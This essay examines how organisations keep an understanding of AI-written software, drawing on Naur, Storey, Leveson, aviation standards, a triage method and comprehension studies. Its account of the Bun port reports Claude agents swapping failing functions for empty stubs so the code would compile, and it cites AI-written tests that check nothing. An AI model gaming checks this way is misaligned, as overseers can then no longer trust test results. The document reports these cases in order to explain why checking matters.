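# Understanding the AI-built systems one runs: what operators need to know, how they lose it, and what counts as competent oversight

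## What it means to understand a system one runs

A system's operator is the organisation that runs it and answers for what it does, whether or not that organisation built it. An operator understands a system when its people know enough to do the work of running it, which includes predicting what it will do, changing it, repairing it and explaining it. Few operators have ever understood everything they run. They buy software from suppliers, inherit it from colleagues who have left, and build on code libraries that nobody on staff has read.

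AI can speed the growth of the part of a system that its operators can't explain. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code while a person prompts and reviews, can produce working software faster than a team can read it. Some products also use AI to do part of their work while they run. A system like this may serve its users well for months. Then it fails, or someone asks for a change, and the operator finds that no one on staff can explain how the relevant part works.

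### Three kinds of unexplained component

A component is a part of a system with its own job, such as a software module, a trained model or an AI agent. Components go unexplained for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The simplest case of not understanding a system is readable code that nobody has read carefully. A coding agent wrote it, the tests passed, and a reviewer approved it after a glance. The code is in an ordinary programming language, and a competent programmer with a free week could work out what it does. The operator can therefore gain this understanding whenever it chooses to pay someone to read the code.

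Operators cannot understand a trained model by reading its contents. Suppose an online shop uses one to score refund requests for likely fraud. The model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted over many examples until its scores were good. No person chose any of those numbers for a reason. An engineer can print them all and still be unable to say why a particular request got a high score. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside such models, but an operator mostly has to learn about one by varying its inputs and watching its outputs.

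An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, such as by sending messages, editing records or making payments. It chooses each step based on what it has just encountered, so even someone who knows the underlying model well might not foresee where a long run of steps will lead. The operator's staff can reconstruct what the agent did from a full record, but if the operator kept no record, later study cannot recover the evidence.

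One system can contain all of these. For example, a coding agent may write the unread code that connects an opaque fraud-detection model to an agent with access to the payment account.

### Understanding is relative to a task

A small module in the same shop, for example, pays a refund automatically if the order is less than 30 days old and the amount is under £50, and passes every other request to a person.

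A clerk on the telephone has to predict what the module will do with a caller's request. Knowing the two thresholds is enough for this, so a clerk who has never seen any code can be right nearly every time.

Now the shop wants to allow refunds for 45 days over Christmas. A developer can change the number in a minute, but it is harder to know what else depends on it. For example, the finance team's monthly report may be correct only if every refund arrives within 30 days of the sale. A developer who does not know about the report will change the number correctly but cause errors in the accounts.

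One night customers start receiving their refunds twice. To repair the module, the engineer on call must know how it communicates with the payment provider. If the provider does not answer within ten seconds, the module resends the request, even though the first one may have gone through. Knowing the thresholds, as the clerk does, or the monthly report, as the developer does, would not help her.

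A customer who has waited three weeks for £60 may ask why. The code compares the amount with a limit of £50, but nothing in the code records why that limit was chosen. Fraud losses may have justified it once, or somebody may have picked a round number. Whoever replies to the customer or to a regulator needs to know why the limit was set as well as what it is.

Each of these people can be fully competent at one task and helpless at another, so whether someone understands the refund module depends on the task.

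### Naur's theory-building view

In the classic paper *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads of how the program handles some part of the world. He considered the program text and its documentation secondary products.

In "Programming as Theory Building", Peter Naur took his sense of the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity when she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the program text corresponds to in the world and why each part is as it is. She can also respond sensibly to a request for a change, because she sees how the request resembles what the program already does.

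Naur cited two cases as evidence, which he knew first-hand or from people who did. In one, a group had built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full annotated code, written design discussions and the original group's advice. But in several major proposals, they overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead suggested patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The original group saw the problems at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

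His other case is closer to an operator's position. A producer sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The producer's own programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on their knowledge of it and the annotated code. The programmers who looked after particular installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's programmers easily resolved.

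Naur therefore held that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought it impossible to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem from scratch. On this view, code that an agent wrote and nobody studied would never have been alive, because no team ever held its theory.

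Two anecdotes are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Naur complained that advocates of programming methods had no controlled experiments, but he had none for his own view either. His claim that a theory cannot be written down rests on the philosophical argument that a good modification depends on seeing similarities between situations, which rules cannot capture any more than they can capture the likeness between two faces. That comparison is weaker now than it was in 1985, because software can recognise faces without anyone having written down the rules. Even if Naur was right that rules cannot express the theory, it does not follow that only a human can have it.

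Recent writers on coding agents also dispute the doctrine. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because agents remember nothing between sessions, a program's theory must live outside minds, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect, run and verify it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) instead holds that well-composed natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively. Agents' forgetfulness shows that they need a written theory, but not that code is enough, since the code that sets the £50 limit does not explain it. Prose could explain the limit, provided that somebody wrote the reason down.

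### Storey's three debts

Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software teams at the University of Victoria, extends Naur's idea to teams that work with AI. Her 2026 paper, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three problems that teams tend to confuse.

Technical debt, the most familiar of the three, is messy or hurried code that makes every later change harder. Cognitive debt, which some researchers call comprehension debt, is the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. Intent debt is the loss of recorded goals and reasons behind a system's design, because documents are missing, vague or out of date. In the shop, a tangle of duplicated refund rules would be technical debt. If nobody knows that the module resends unanswered requests, that is cognitive debt. The £50 limit is intent debt because it has no recorded reason.

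A team can clear one of these debts and still carry the others. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, since it can tidy code and write tests, but to make the other two grow faster. A developer who writes code by hand, even bad code, comes to understand some of it, while one who accepts an agent's code may not. The debts also make each other worse: newcomers cannot accurately understand a system whose purpose nobody recorded, and people who understand a system poorly make poor design decisions. The reason for a decision is best recorded at the time, because it may be impossible to recover later, whereas programmers can clean up messy code years afterwards.

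Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course that was building a product over a semester and adding features fast. By week eight, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, no one on the team could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. In an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), she described another team on which a single student had supervised the AI and supposedly knew all the code, but could not make changes safely either.

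This is a teacher's diagnosis of one class, with no comparison team that worked without AI, and student projects became unmanageable long before coding agents existed. But Storey also cites experienced developers, including Simon Willison, who describe getting lost in their own projects and finding it harder to add features with confidence. She records the objection, from Michael Würsch among others, that this is just poor engineering discipline, which clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough tests would prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes new structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team has to hold itself back to keep up. She therefore claims only that the speed of accumulation and the difficulty of noticing it are new.

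Storey uses "cognitive debt" to describe a project rather than any single developer. Some other researchers use it to mean an individual's reduced mental engagement when working with AI. Storey and Naur both write about code, and their ideas apply only partly to trained models, because no team ever had a theory of a model's individual parameters to lose.

### Sharing the understanding out

No one person has to understand the whole system, as long as the team's members together understand enough to change it safely and coordinate their work. Storey points to a 1988 field study of large software projects in which no one developer understood the whole system. In the shop, the clerk knows the thresholds, the developer knows about the monthly report, the engineer knows what the module does when the payment provider doesn't respond, and a finance manager remembers why the limit is £50. Together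 they understand the refund module quite well.

Problems start when nobody covers a gap. If the engineer leaves and no one else knows about the repeated requests, everyone who remains can still do their own job, so nobody has reason to notice the loss until the night of the double payments. A milder failure occurs when someone does know, but the others have lost track of who it is. A supplier may also hold the knowledge, as one did for Naur's monitoring system, and this works as long as the supplier remains available to help.

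Managers who trust a team without following its work rely on someone in it to understand that work. When agents write the code, there may be no such person. This weakens the argument, which some practitioners have made to Storey, that a team often does not need to understand its system at all because managers have always had to trust people whose work they could not follow.

### The argument from control

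Naur and Storey explain why teams that don't understand their systems get stuck. Safety engineering suggests that this lack of understanding is also dangerous. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. She uses "controller" for anything that acts on a process to keep it within limits, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a piece of software.

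A controller must meet four conditions. It needs a goal, such as a temperature to maintain or a danger to prevent, and a means of acting on the process. It needs a model of the process, which covers how the variables should relate, what state the process is in now and how that state can change. It also needs a way to observe the process, because feedback keeps the model up to date. The controller uses the model to choose its actions, so when the model does not match the real process, it will choose actions for a situation that does not exist. This can happen even when every part works as its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander's software treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

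The double refunds follow the same pattern. The module's goal is to pay each valid refund once, it can send payments, and it observes the provider's replies. When a reply goes missing, the module's record, which is its model, still lists the refund as unpaid, so the module pays again.

According to Leveson, people who supervise automation need a model of the automation as well as of the process it controls. An on-call engineer may see duplicate payments, have the authority to intervene, and know what outcome she wants. But if she doesn't know that the payment module resends unanswered requests, she may restart it and cause more duplicates.

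Leveson's longest example shows that observation is of little use without a model of the system. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a constant in the flight software as -0.1992476 instead of -1.992476. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the launcher another $433 million. Signs of the error appeared during launch preparations and again in the countdown, but according to the accident board, which Leveson quotes, the people involved did not sufficiently recognise or understand what the error would do.

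An operator's model of a system can also be right at first and then go out of date. In 1998, operators lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory, partly because nobody had told them about a change in a software procedure. This problem deserves particular attention where coding agents alter components every day.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing on safety management with nuclear power in mind, give nearly the same list as Leveson: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function, which takes the place of Leveson's goal. Both lists come from control theory, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Leveson's cases make it credible that a wrong model can lead to an accident, but they do not measure how often a wrong model, rather than some other fault, does so.

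The argument leaves two questions open, and much of the dispute about AI-built systems is about them. The first is how detailed the model of the system must be. A thermostat needs only the current and desired temperatures, while air traffic control needs a model of a whole airspace. An engineer who restores yesterday's version of the refund module needs to know little more than that it worked. So the need for a model does not by itself require anyone to read every line of code.

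The other question is whether a human must have this understanding. Leveson's controller may be human or automated, and an automated one carries its model in its control logic. Naur would have said that the knowledge that matters is inseparable from people. Leveson's conditions don't require a human, so they are compatible with the view that tests, proofs and AI diagnosis could be enough. But whoever supervises the diagnosing system would still need a model of that system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also argued, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), that supervisors lose the practice their role depends on.

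### How much code AI now writes

The best-known figures on scale are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80% of the lines the company merged into production in May 2026 to its model Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025.

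The two percentages measure slightly different things, and neither is typical of the industry. A study in the journal *Science*, reported by Fortune (2026) in January, found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub that came from the United States. Another of Anthropic's self-reported numbers may be more relevant to understanding than the percentages. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic now describes human review as a bottleneck.

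## Deciding how much understanding each component needs

An operator cannot study everything it runs, so it has to decide which components its staff must be able to explain and which they can leave unread. Some people would leave nearly all of them unread, which is more defensible than it sounds.

### The case for doing without

Programmers have long relied on code they don't read. A compiler turns their source code into machine instructions, and very few programmers look at the result. They trust it because compilers have translated a vast number of programs correctly. Some argue that if coding agents become as dependable, people will write instructions in English and care just as little about the code the agents produce.

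But a compiler's input determines what its output must do, because the programming language is precisely defined. An English request leaves much more open. For example, "Pay small refunds automatically" doesn't specify what a refund module should do when the payment provider fails to reply, so the agent has to choose, and it may choose differently another day. A programmer who ignores the machine code can still find out what the program does by reading her source code. If an agent writes the source code and she doesn't read that either, she has only her request to go on.

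Medicine is a better precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady mood for half a century without being sure why it works. They had good evidence that both drugs helped, which mattered more to patients than an explanation. Doctors have also done harm by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong.

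The same reasoning applies to opaque diagnostic models. Where doctors know little about the underlying causes, a careful test of a model's accuracy is better evidence than an account of how it reaches its answers. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it will miss diagnoses it could have made. But a hospital should use such a model only for the exact task researchers have validated it for, compare it with current practice before relying on it, and audit it again as clinical conditions change.

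Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a philosophical version of this view called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had set out in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It holds that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's result without knowing how the system reached it, as long as the system is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability could come from checking its results against known solutions and experimental data, from testing whether they depend on some quirk of the model, from the history of similar methods, and from expert judgement.

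They also argue against relying on explanations. Suppose a second program highlights the parts of a skin image that led a model to diagnose cancer. A doctor needs some reason to believe the highlighting is accurate, and if she cannot inspect the second program either, she still has to ask whether it is reliable. This is a good argument against explanation tools added to an opaque model afterwards. It applies much less to ordinary code, which an engineer can read directly, or to a model simple enough to work through by hand.

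Reliability in this sense takes more than a high score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that the network's results still could not justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network ignored.

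To see what is wrong with the network, someone has to understand crime and know what the test measured, but doesn't have to understand the network's inner workings. An operator that adopts computational reliabilism therefore needs people who can judge the evidence about a component, even if they don't understand the component itself.

### When conditions change

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that new information can overturn. Most often, that new information is a change in conditions. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the American market, although he notes reports that many of the claims for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came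 close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. The mismatch shows that those hospitals could not rely on Watson's American record, though it does not prove that Watson was wrong.

Using a model can change the conditions that made it accurate. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. The ranking was accurate because hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have withdrawn that treatment from them. Testing the model on past records could not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received the extra care. Recognizing it required someone who knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma.

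Aviation regulators accept a good service record as evidence, within limits. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European regulator EASA, covers manufacturers that want to reuse approved software in a new installation. A manufacturer should review the software's service history, plan how to resolve any safety problems, and confirm that the original development was rigorous enough for the new use. It can then rely on the old approval if it leaves the software unchanged. Otherwise, it should analyse what its changes affect, then verify the modified software accordingly.

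An operator can apply this distinction too. Two years of correct refunds are good evidence about a refund module until the shop changes the module, its payment provider or its refund policy. After such a change, someone has to work out how much of the old evidence is still relevant, which takes some understanding of the module.

According to Durán and Jongsma, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that sensitive fields such as medicine should exclude black-box models and use interpretable ones, whose reasoning people can follow. The researchers in the pneumonia case did this, preferring a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. However, people can also misread interpretable models. A model may link a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital, and a reader may wrongly conclude that one causes the other.

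Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on the task, and an operator can often test it. The shop from earlier could build a short points-based score alongside its fraud model and compare the two on last year's refund requests. If the simple score catches nearly as much fraud, the opaque model adds little and makes errors harder to find. If it misses far more, the shop has to weigh the extra losses against the value of being able to follow each decision.

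The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Durán and Jongsma count transparency as one contributor to reliability, and they argue that a reliable result is not enough to justify acting on it. Even when a warning that a premature baby may develop sepsis is trustworthy, doctors still have to decide whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms, because both choices carry risks.

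### What tests, proofs and monitoring guarantee

For software, evidence of reliability mostly comes from behavioural tests, formal proofs and monitoring. Each can replace some human understanding, and each has gaps.

A behavioural test runs a component on chosen inputs and compares the results with the answers the test's author expected. Passing shows only that the component gave those answers on those inputs under test conditions. The tests do not cover situations nobody thought of, and they cannot reveal that the expected answers were wrong. The refund module could pass a hundred tests of its thresholds without ever being tested for what happens when the payment provider fails to reply. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a gap between software that appears to work and software that is correct, which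 widens when developers accept AI-written code because it seemed fine when they ran it.

AI can also write tests that check nothing. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test calls the function, calls it again to get the "expected" answer, and compares the two. If the function is wrong, it is wrong both times and the test passes. An operator can catch such tests by planting faults in the component and seeing whether any test fails.

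A formal proof that a component's code meets its specification covers every possible input. Engineers write the specification, a mathematical statement of what the component must do, and a program checks each step of the proof. This is the strongest replacement for reading code, because nobody has to read the code or the proof, even if an AI system wrote both.

People do have to understand the specification. Suppose someone proved that the refund module pays only when the order is less than 30 days old and the amount is under £50. The module could still pay the same refund twice, because the specification does not mention repeated payments. A proof also depends on assumptions about the outside world, such as how the payment provider handles duplicate requests. Some components have no adequate specification. The shop trained a model to identify fraudulent refund requests because nobody can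 state in a formula which requests are fraudulent.

Operators use monitoring with rollback to keep failures short, on the assumption that some will happen. The operator watches the component, often after releasing a new version to a few users first, and restores the previous version if something looks wrong. Staff can do this with almost no knowledge of the code. But they have to notice the failure, and restoring the old version does not undo what the new one has already done. Restoring yesterday's refund module will stop new double payments but will not recover the money already sent. Rollback also doesn't help if the previous version had the same fault, or if the new version has converted stored data into a form that the old one cannot read.

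These methods work better together, because monitoring can catch a case that the tests omitted. But they can all still fail if the staff misunderstand what the component is meant to do. If everyone wrongly believes that the £50 limit applies to each item rather than each order, they will build that mistake into the tests, the specification and the alarms. An AI system that diagnoses failures can help once something has visibly gone wrong, but nobody will ask it about a mistake that looks like normal operation.

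### Verify the output or qualify the tool

Engineers who build aircraft software must either verify what a tool produces or qualify the tool, which means assembling evidence that it is dependable enough for the job. This rule comes from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and DO-330, its companion on software tools. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, explains that engineers need to qualify an automated checking tool if they don't plan to review its output manually. According to LDRA, another tool vendor, DO-330 also covers automated code generators.

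Tool qualification has five levels. According to EASA, the level depends on how engineers use the tool and how it could affect their work. A tool that writes code needs stronger evidence than one that checks code, because it can put an error into an aircraft, while a checking tool can only miss one. At the strictest level, the testing approaches what DO-178C requires for the most critical flight software. EASA accepts DO-178C as one way to satisfy its regulations, but not the only way.

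The rule only requires engineers to use a qualified tool or check the tool's output. It does not require anyone to understand how the tool works inside.

For AI coding tools, checking the output is currently the only option left. Seres, whose company sells AI software for safety-critical development, judged in September 2025 that qualification was not feasible for large language models, which coding agents run on. One likely obstacle is that qualification suits a fixed tool with a defined job, whereas a language model accepts almost any request and its supplier may replace it within months. Seres therefore recommends labelling everything AI generates and recording whether someone has reviewed it.

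Others in the field work similarly. leocamello's *DO-178C Traceability* describes a small project in which AI output counts as a draft until a person has reviewed it and a script has verified its structure. Anyone can read the scripts, which have more than 700 tests of their own. Qt, a software vendor, applies its Axivion checking tool to AI-written code exactly as it does to human-written code. Their caution fits the assessment in *Culture Clashes* (2026) that language models are useful in safety-critical engineering but still prone to errors. However, this evidence covers only what vendors and one small project do, and a regulator might take a different view.

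An operator outside aviation can apply the same rule. Nobody has qualified its coding agent, so the operator has to check what the agent writes, but compilers, tests and other fixed programs can do much of the checking.

### The port of Bun

A large software project in 2026 came close to this arrangement. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days that May. He was the only engineer supervising, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

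The old code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read it, or more than 33 working weeks. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours.

Sumner could not have read all of that in 11 days, so he relied mainly on other checks. Bun already had a large test suite that did not depend on Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the code once the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests had really run. The Rust compiler also rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused many of Bun's crashes, except in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the new code.

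At least two separate copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They were told to assume it was wrong and could not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner read the guide for translating Zig into Rust, sampled the reviewers' output, and compared a lot of the new code with the original himself. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty ones that would compile but do nothing. He noticed and changed the instructions.

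By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. One piece of code looked almost the same in both languages, but the Rust version ran only in the developers' own builds, so a feature broke in the released ones. The agents had also left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The test suite had passed with both faults present. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release. Anthropic has shipped it inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the program.

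The port is good evidence that one engineer can supervise a change far too large to read, but weaker evidence that nobody has to understand the result. The agents translated the old code almost mechanically, and Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program. The team also had the old program as a detailed specification, and tests accumulated over years. A shop that asks an agent for a new refund module has none of these advantages.

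### Sorting the components

An operator can decide how much understanding a component needs by working through four questions in order.

1. **How bad could the worst credible failure be?** Count harm to customers and the public as well as the operator's own losses, and include failures that nobody would notice for weeks. If someone could die or the business could collapse, people on staff must be able to predict, repair and explain the component, whatever the answers to the other questions.
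2. **Can the operator undo the damage?** Restoring an old web page undoes a bad layout, but restoring an old payment module doesn't bring back the money. If the damage is permanent, staff have to prevent the failure, and rollback is worth little.
3. **How often do the component and its surroundings change?** A good record lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. If a component changes every week, someone has to keep up with it or gather fresh evidence every week.
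4. **Would the tests catch a serious fault?** Plant a few faults and see. Give less credit to tests from the same agent that wrote the code, since it may have misread the request in the same way both times.

EASA's guidance also uses a safety assessment to assign each piece of software a level based on how serious its failure would be, and that level determines what the developer must do. For Level D software, at the low end, the official definition of the certified product includes neither the source code nor the design description.

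For the online shop, the answers might look like this:

| Component | Worst credible failure | Can the shop undo it? | Rate of change | Tests | What staff need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales reporting tool | A wrong chart | Yes, by running it again | Monthly | Few | Know its data sources and how to restore the last version |
| Refund module | Many double payments | Partly | A few times a year | Good on thresholds, poor on provider failures | Two people who can repair it, and recorded reasons for its limits |
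| Fraud model | Refusing honest customers for weeks | Partly | Fraud patterns shift constantly | Accuracy on past requests | Know its training data and weak spots, and when to switch it off |
| Payment ledger | Lost or false records of who owes what | Often not | Rarely | Strong | Several people who can explain every rule and have read the critical code |
| Agent with access to payments | Large payments to the wrong people | Rarely | Behaviour varies with each run | Weak | Know its permissions, keep a full record, and approve each payment |

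Nobody can read the fraud model or the agent line by line, so staff have to learn when each one fails and control what it can do.

If the shop can't understand a component as well as it needs to, it can change the system so that the component needs less understanding. For example, a daily cap of £2,000 on automatic refunds, enforced by a separate piece of code that somebody has read, limits how much the shop can lose through a badly understood module. The shop can relax about the components that need the least understanding. Alenezi, who argues for strict specifications in business software, accepts that developers can judge prototypes and experiments by behaviour alone.

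### Putting a price on it

For components in the middle, a rough calculation can help decide how much effort is worthwhile. Part of the yearly cost of not understanding a component is its number of failures per year, times the extra hours each failure lasts because nobody understands the component, times the hourly cost of a failure.

Suppose a payment ledger and a reporting tool each fail twice a year, and each failure lasts three hours longer than it would if someone on staff understood the component. If an hour of downtime costs $50,000 for the ledger and $200 for the reporting tool, the six extra hours cost $300,000 a year for the ledger and $1,200 for the reporting tool. If keeping two people familiar with either component takes $40,000 of staff time a year, the operator should clearly pay for it for the ledger but not for the reporting tool. The spending breaks even when an hour of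 downtime costs about $6,700.

All these numbers are invented, and the extra three hours would be the hardest to estimate in practice. The calculation also leaves out some benefits of understanding. Engineers who know a component can prevent some failures and change the component more quickly and safely. For a component that the shop changes often, these benefits may be worth more than shorter failures.

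A fixed cost per hour can also mislead. Ten minutes of double refunds may cost very little, while a whole weekend of them could empty the account. Some failures don't stop the component at all. If the reporting tool overstates sales for three months without anyone noticing, the shop may order far too much stock, and the $200-an-hour figure won't capture that loss. Treating components separately also hides the risk that they fail together. If the same agent wrote twenty cheap components and made the same mistake in each, they could all fail on the same day.

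The risk of rare catastrophes is the hardest to estimate. Suppose the ledger has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that costs $500 million. On average this adds $500,000 a year, more than all the ordinary failures put together. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds only $50,000. The operator can't tell from experience which chance is right. Even if every year carried the same independent risk, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly chances above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take about 300 years without one.

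The average is also the wrong number for a business that could not survive the loss, since it would no longer exist to benefit from the good years. An operator should therefore leave any component that could cause such a loss out of the calculation, and decide how well staff must understand it based only on how severe the loss would be.

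## Testing whether anyone understands a component

The online shop has decided that two of its staff must be able to repair the refund module, and it now has to find out whether any two can. A few years ago, it could have checked who had changed the module recently. To add a working feature to existing code, a developer usually had to find where it belonged, trace how the surrounding parts fitted together and think about what the change might break. A working feature was therefore fair evidence that she understood the code around it. With a coding agent, she can skip most of that work and still deliver the feature.

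In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, the students' code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and they finished the first step in half the time. On a quiz about the application after each session, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. One student's code passed nine tests with Copilot, but the student got none of the four points for predicting the effect of removing a piece of the existing code.

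Every student worked without Copilot first, so by the second quiz they had already spent half an hour in the same application. That should have raised their second score, although tiredness may have lowered it. Either way, the shop can't tell from a working feature whether its author understands the module, so it has to test her directly.

### Five kinds of test

Researchers mostly use five kinds of test, which an operator can copy:

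- Recall: without looking, the engineer says what the component contains, or recognises which of two pieces of code comes from it.
- Purpose: she looks at a piece of the code and says what it is for.
- Prediction: she says what would happen if someone changed or removed a piece.
- Planted faults: someone puts errors into a copy, and she looks for them.
- Extension: she adds a feature without an agent to write it for her.

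These tests don't measure the same thing. Someone can do well on one and badly on another, and so can a whole group.

### Recall, purpose and prediction

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements.

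The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from any snippets in the questions. Nobody had warned them about the quiz. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
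| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

A student who guessed would pick the right snippet half the time, so the agent users could barely tell their own code from an imitation. This suggests that many of them had hardly read it. Failing to recognise the code matters little in itself, because an engineer can look up what a file contains, but their lower scores for understanding the code's purpose show that they had also missed something more useful.

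The equal scores on prediction are harder to interpret. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved even though they didn't know the code. One question showed the line that displays the game's status, including the label the program uses to find that line, and asked what would happen if someone changed the label in only one place. The status would stop updating, which a student with some general experience of web programming could work out from the snippet alone.

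A prediction question tests knowledge of a component only if the answer depends on something outside the code shown. Any programmer can predict that a 45-day refund window will allow refunds on older orders, but only someone who knows the wider system will mention that the change would also affect the finance team's monthly report.

The experiment is limited evidence about companies. The participants were students on a single small project, working with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. An AI model wrote the questions from each student's code, although the researchers checked samples by hand and found nearly all of them valid. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment compares two ways of using AI.

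### Planted faults

Finding faults is closer to what an on-call engineer does. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers on code they had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI chat tool, and code they had never seen.

Each participant first wrote one short program unaided and another with the chat tool, and read the description of a third without writing it. The programs removed a line break from text, turned percentages into grades, and calculated invoices. The experimenter then planted faults in all three, for example by shifting a number by one, reversing a condition, or swapping a plus for a minus. The code still ran, but it gave wrong results or crashed. The experimenter put four faults in each participant's own programs and five in the unseen one, so that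 nobody could stop looking after reaching a known total.

| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The modelled times allow for differences in skill and task and give less weight to a few very slow searches. The plain averages are longer, at 37, 60 and 109 seconds. Participants took 2.68 times as long on unseen code as on self-written code, which is 168% longer. Oertel and colleagues mistakenly write that participants took 268% longer on self-written code than on unseen code.

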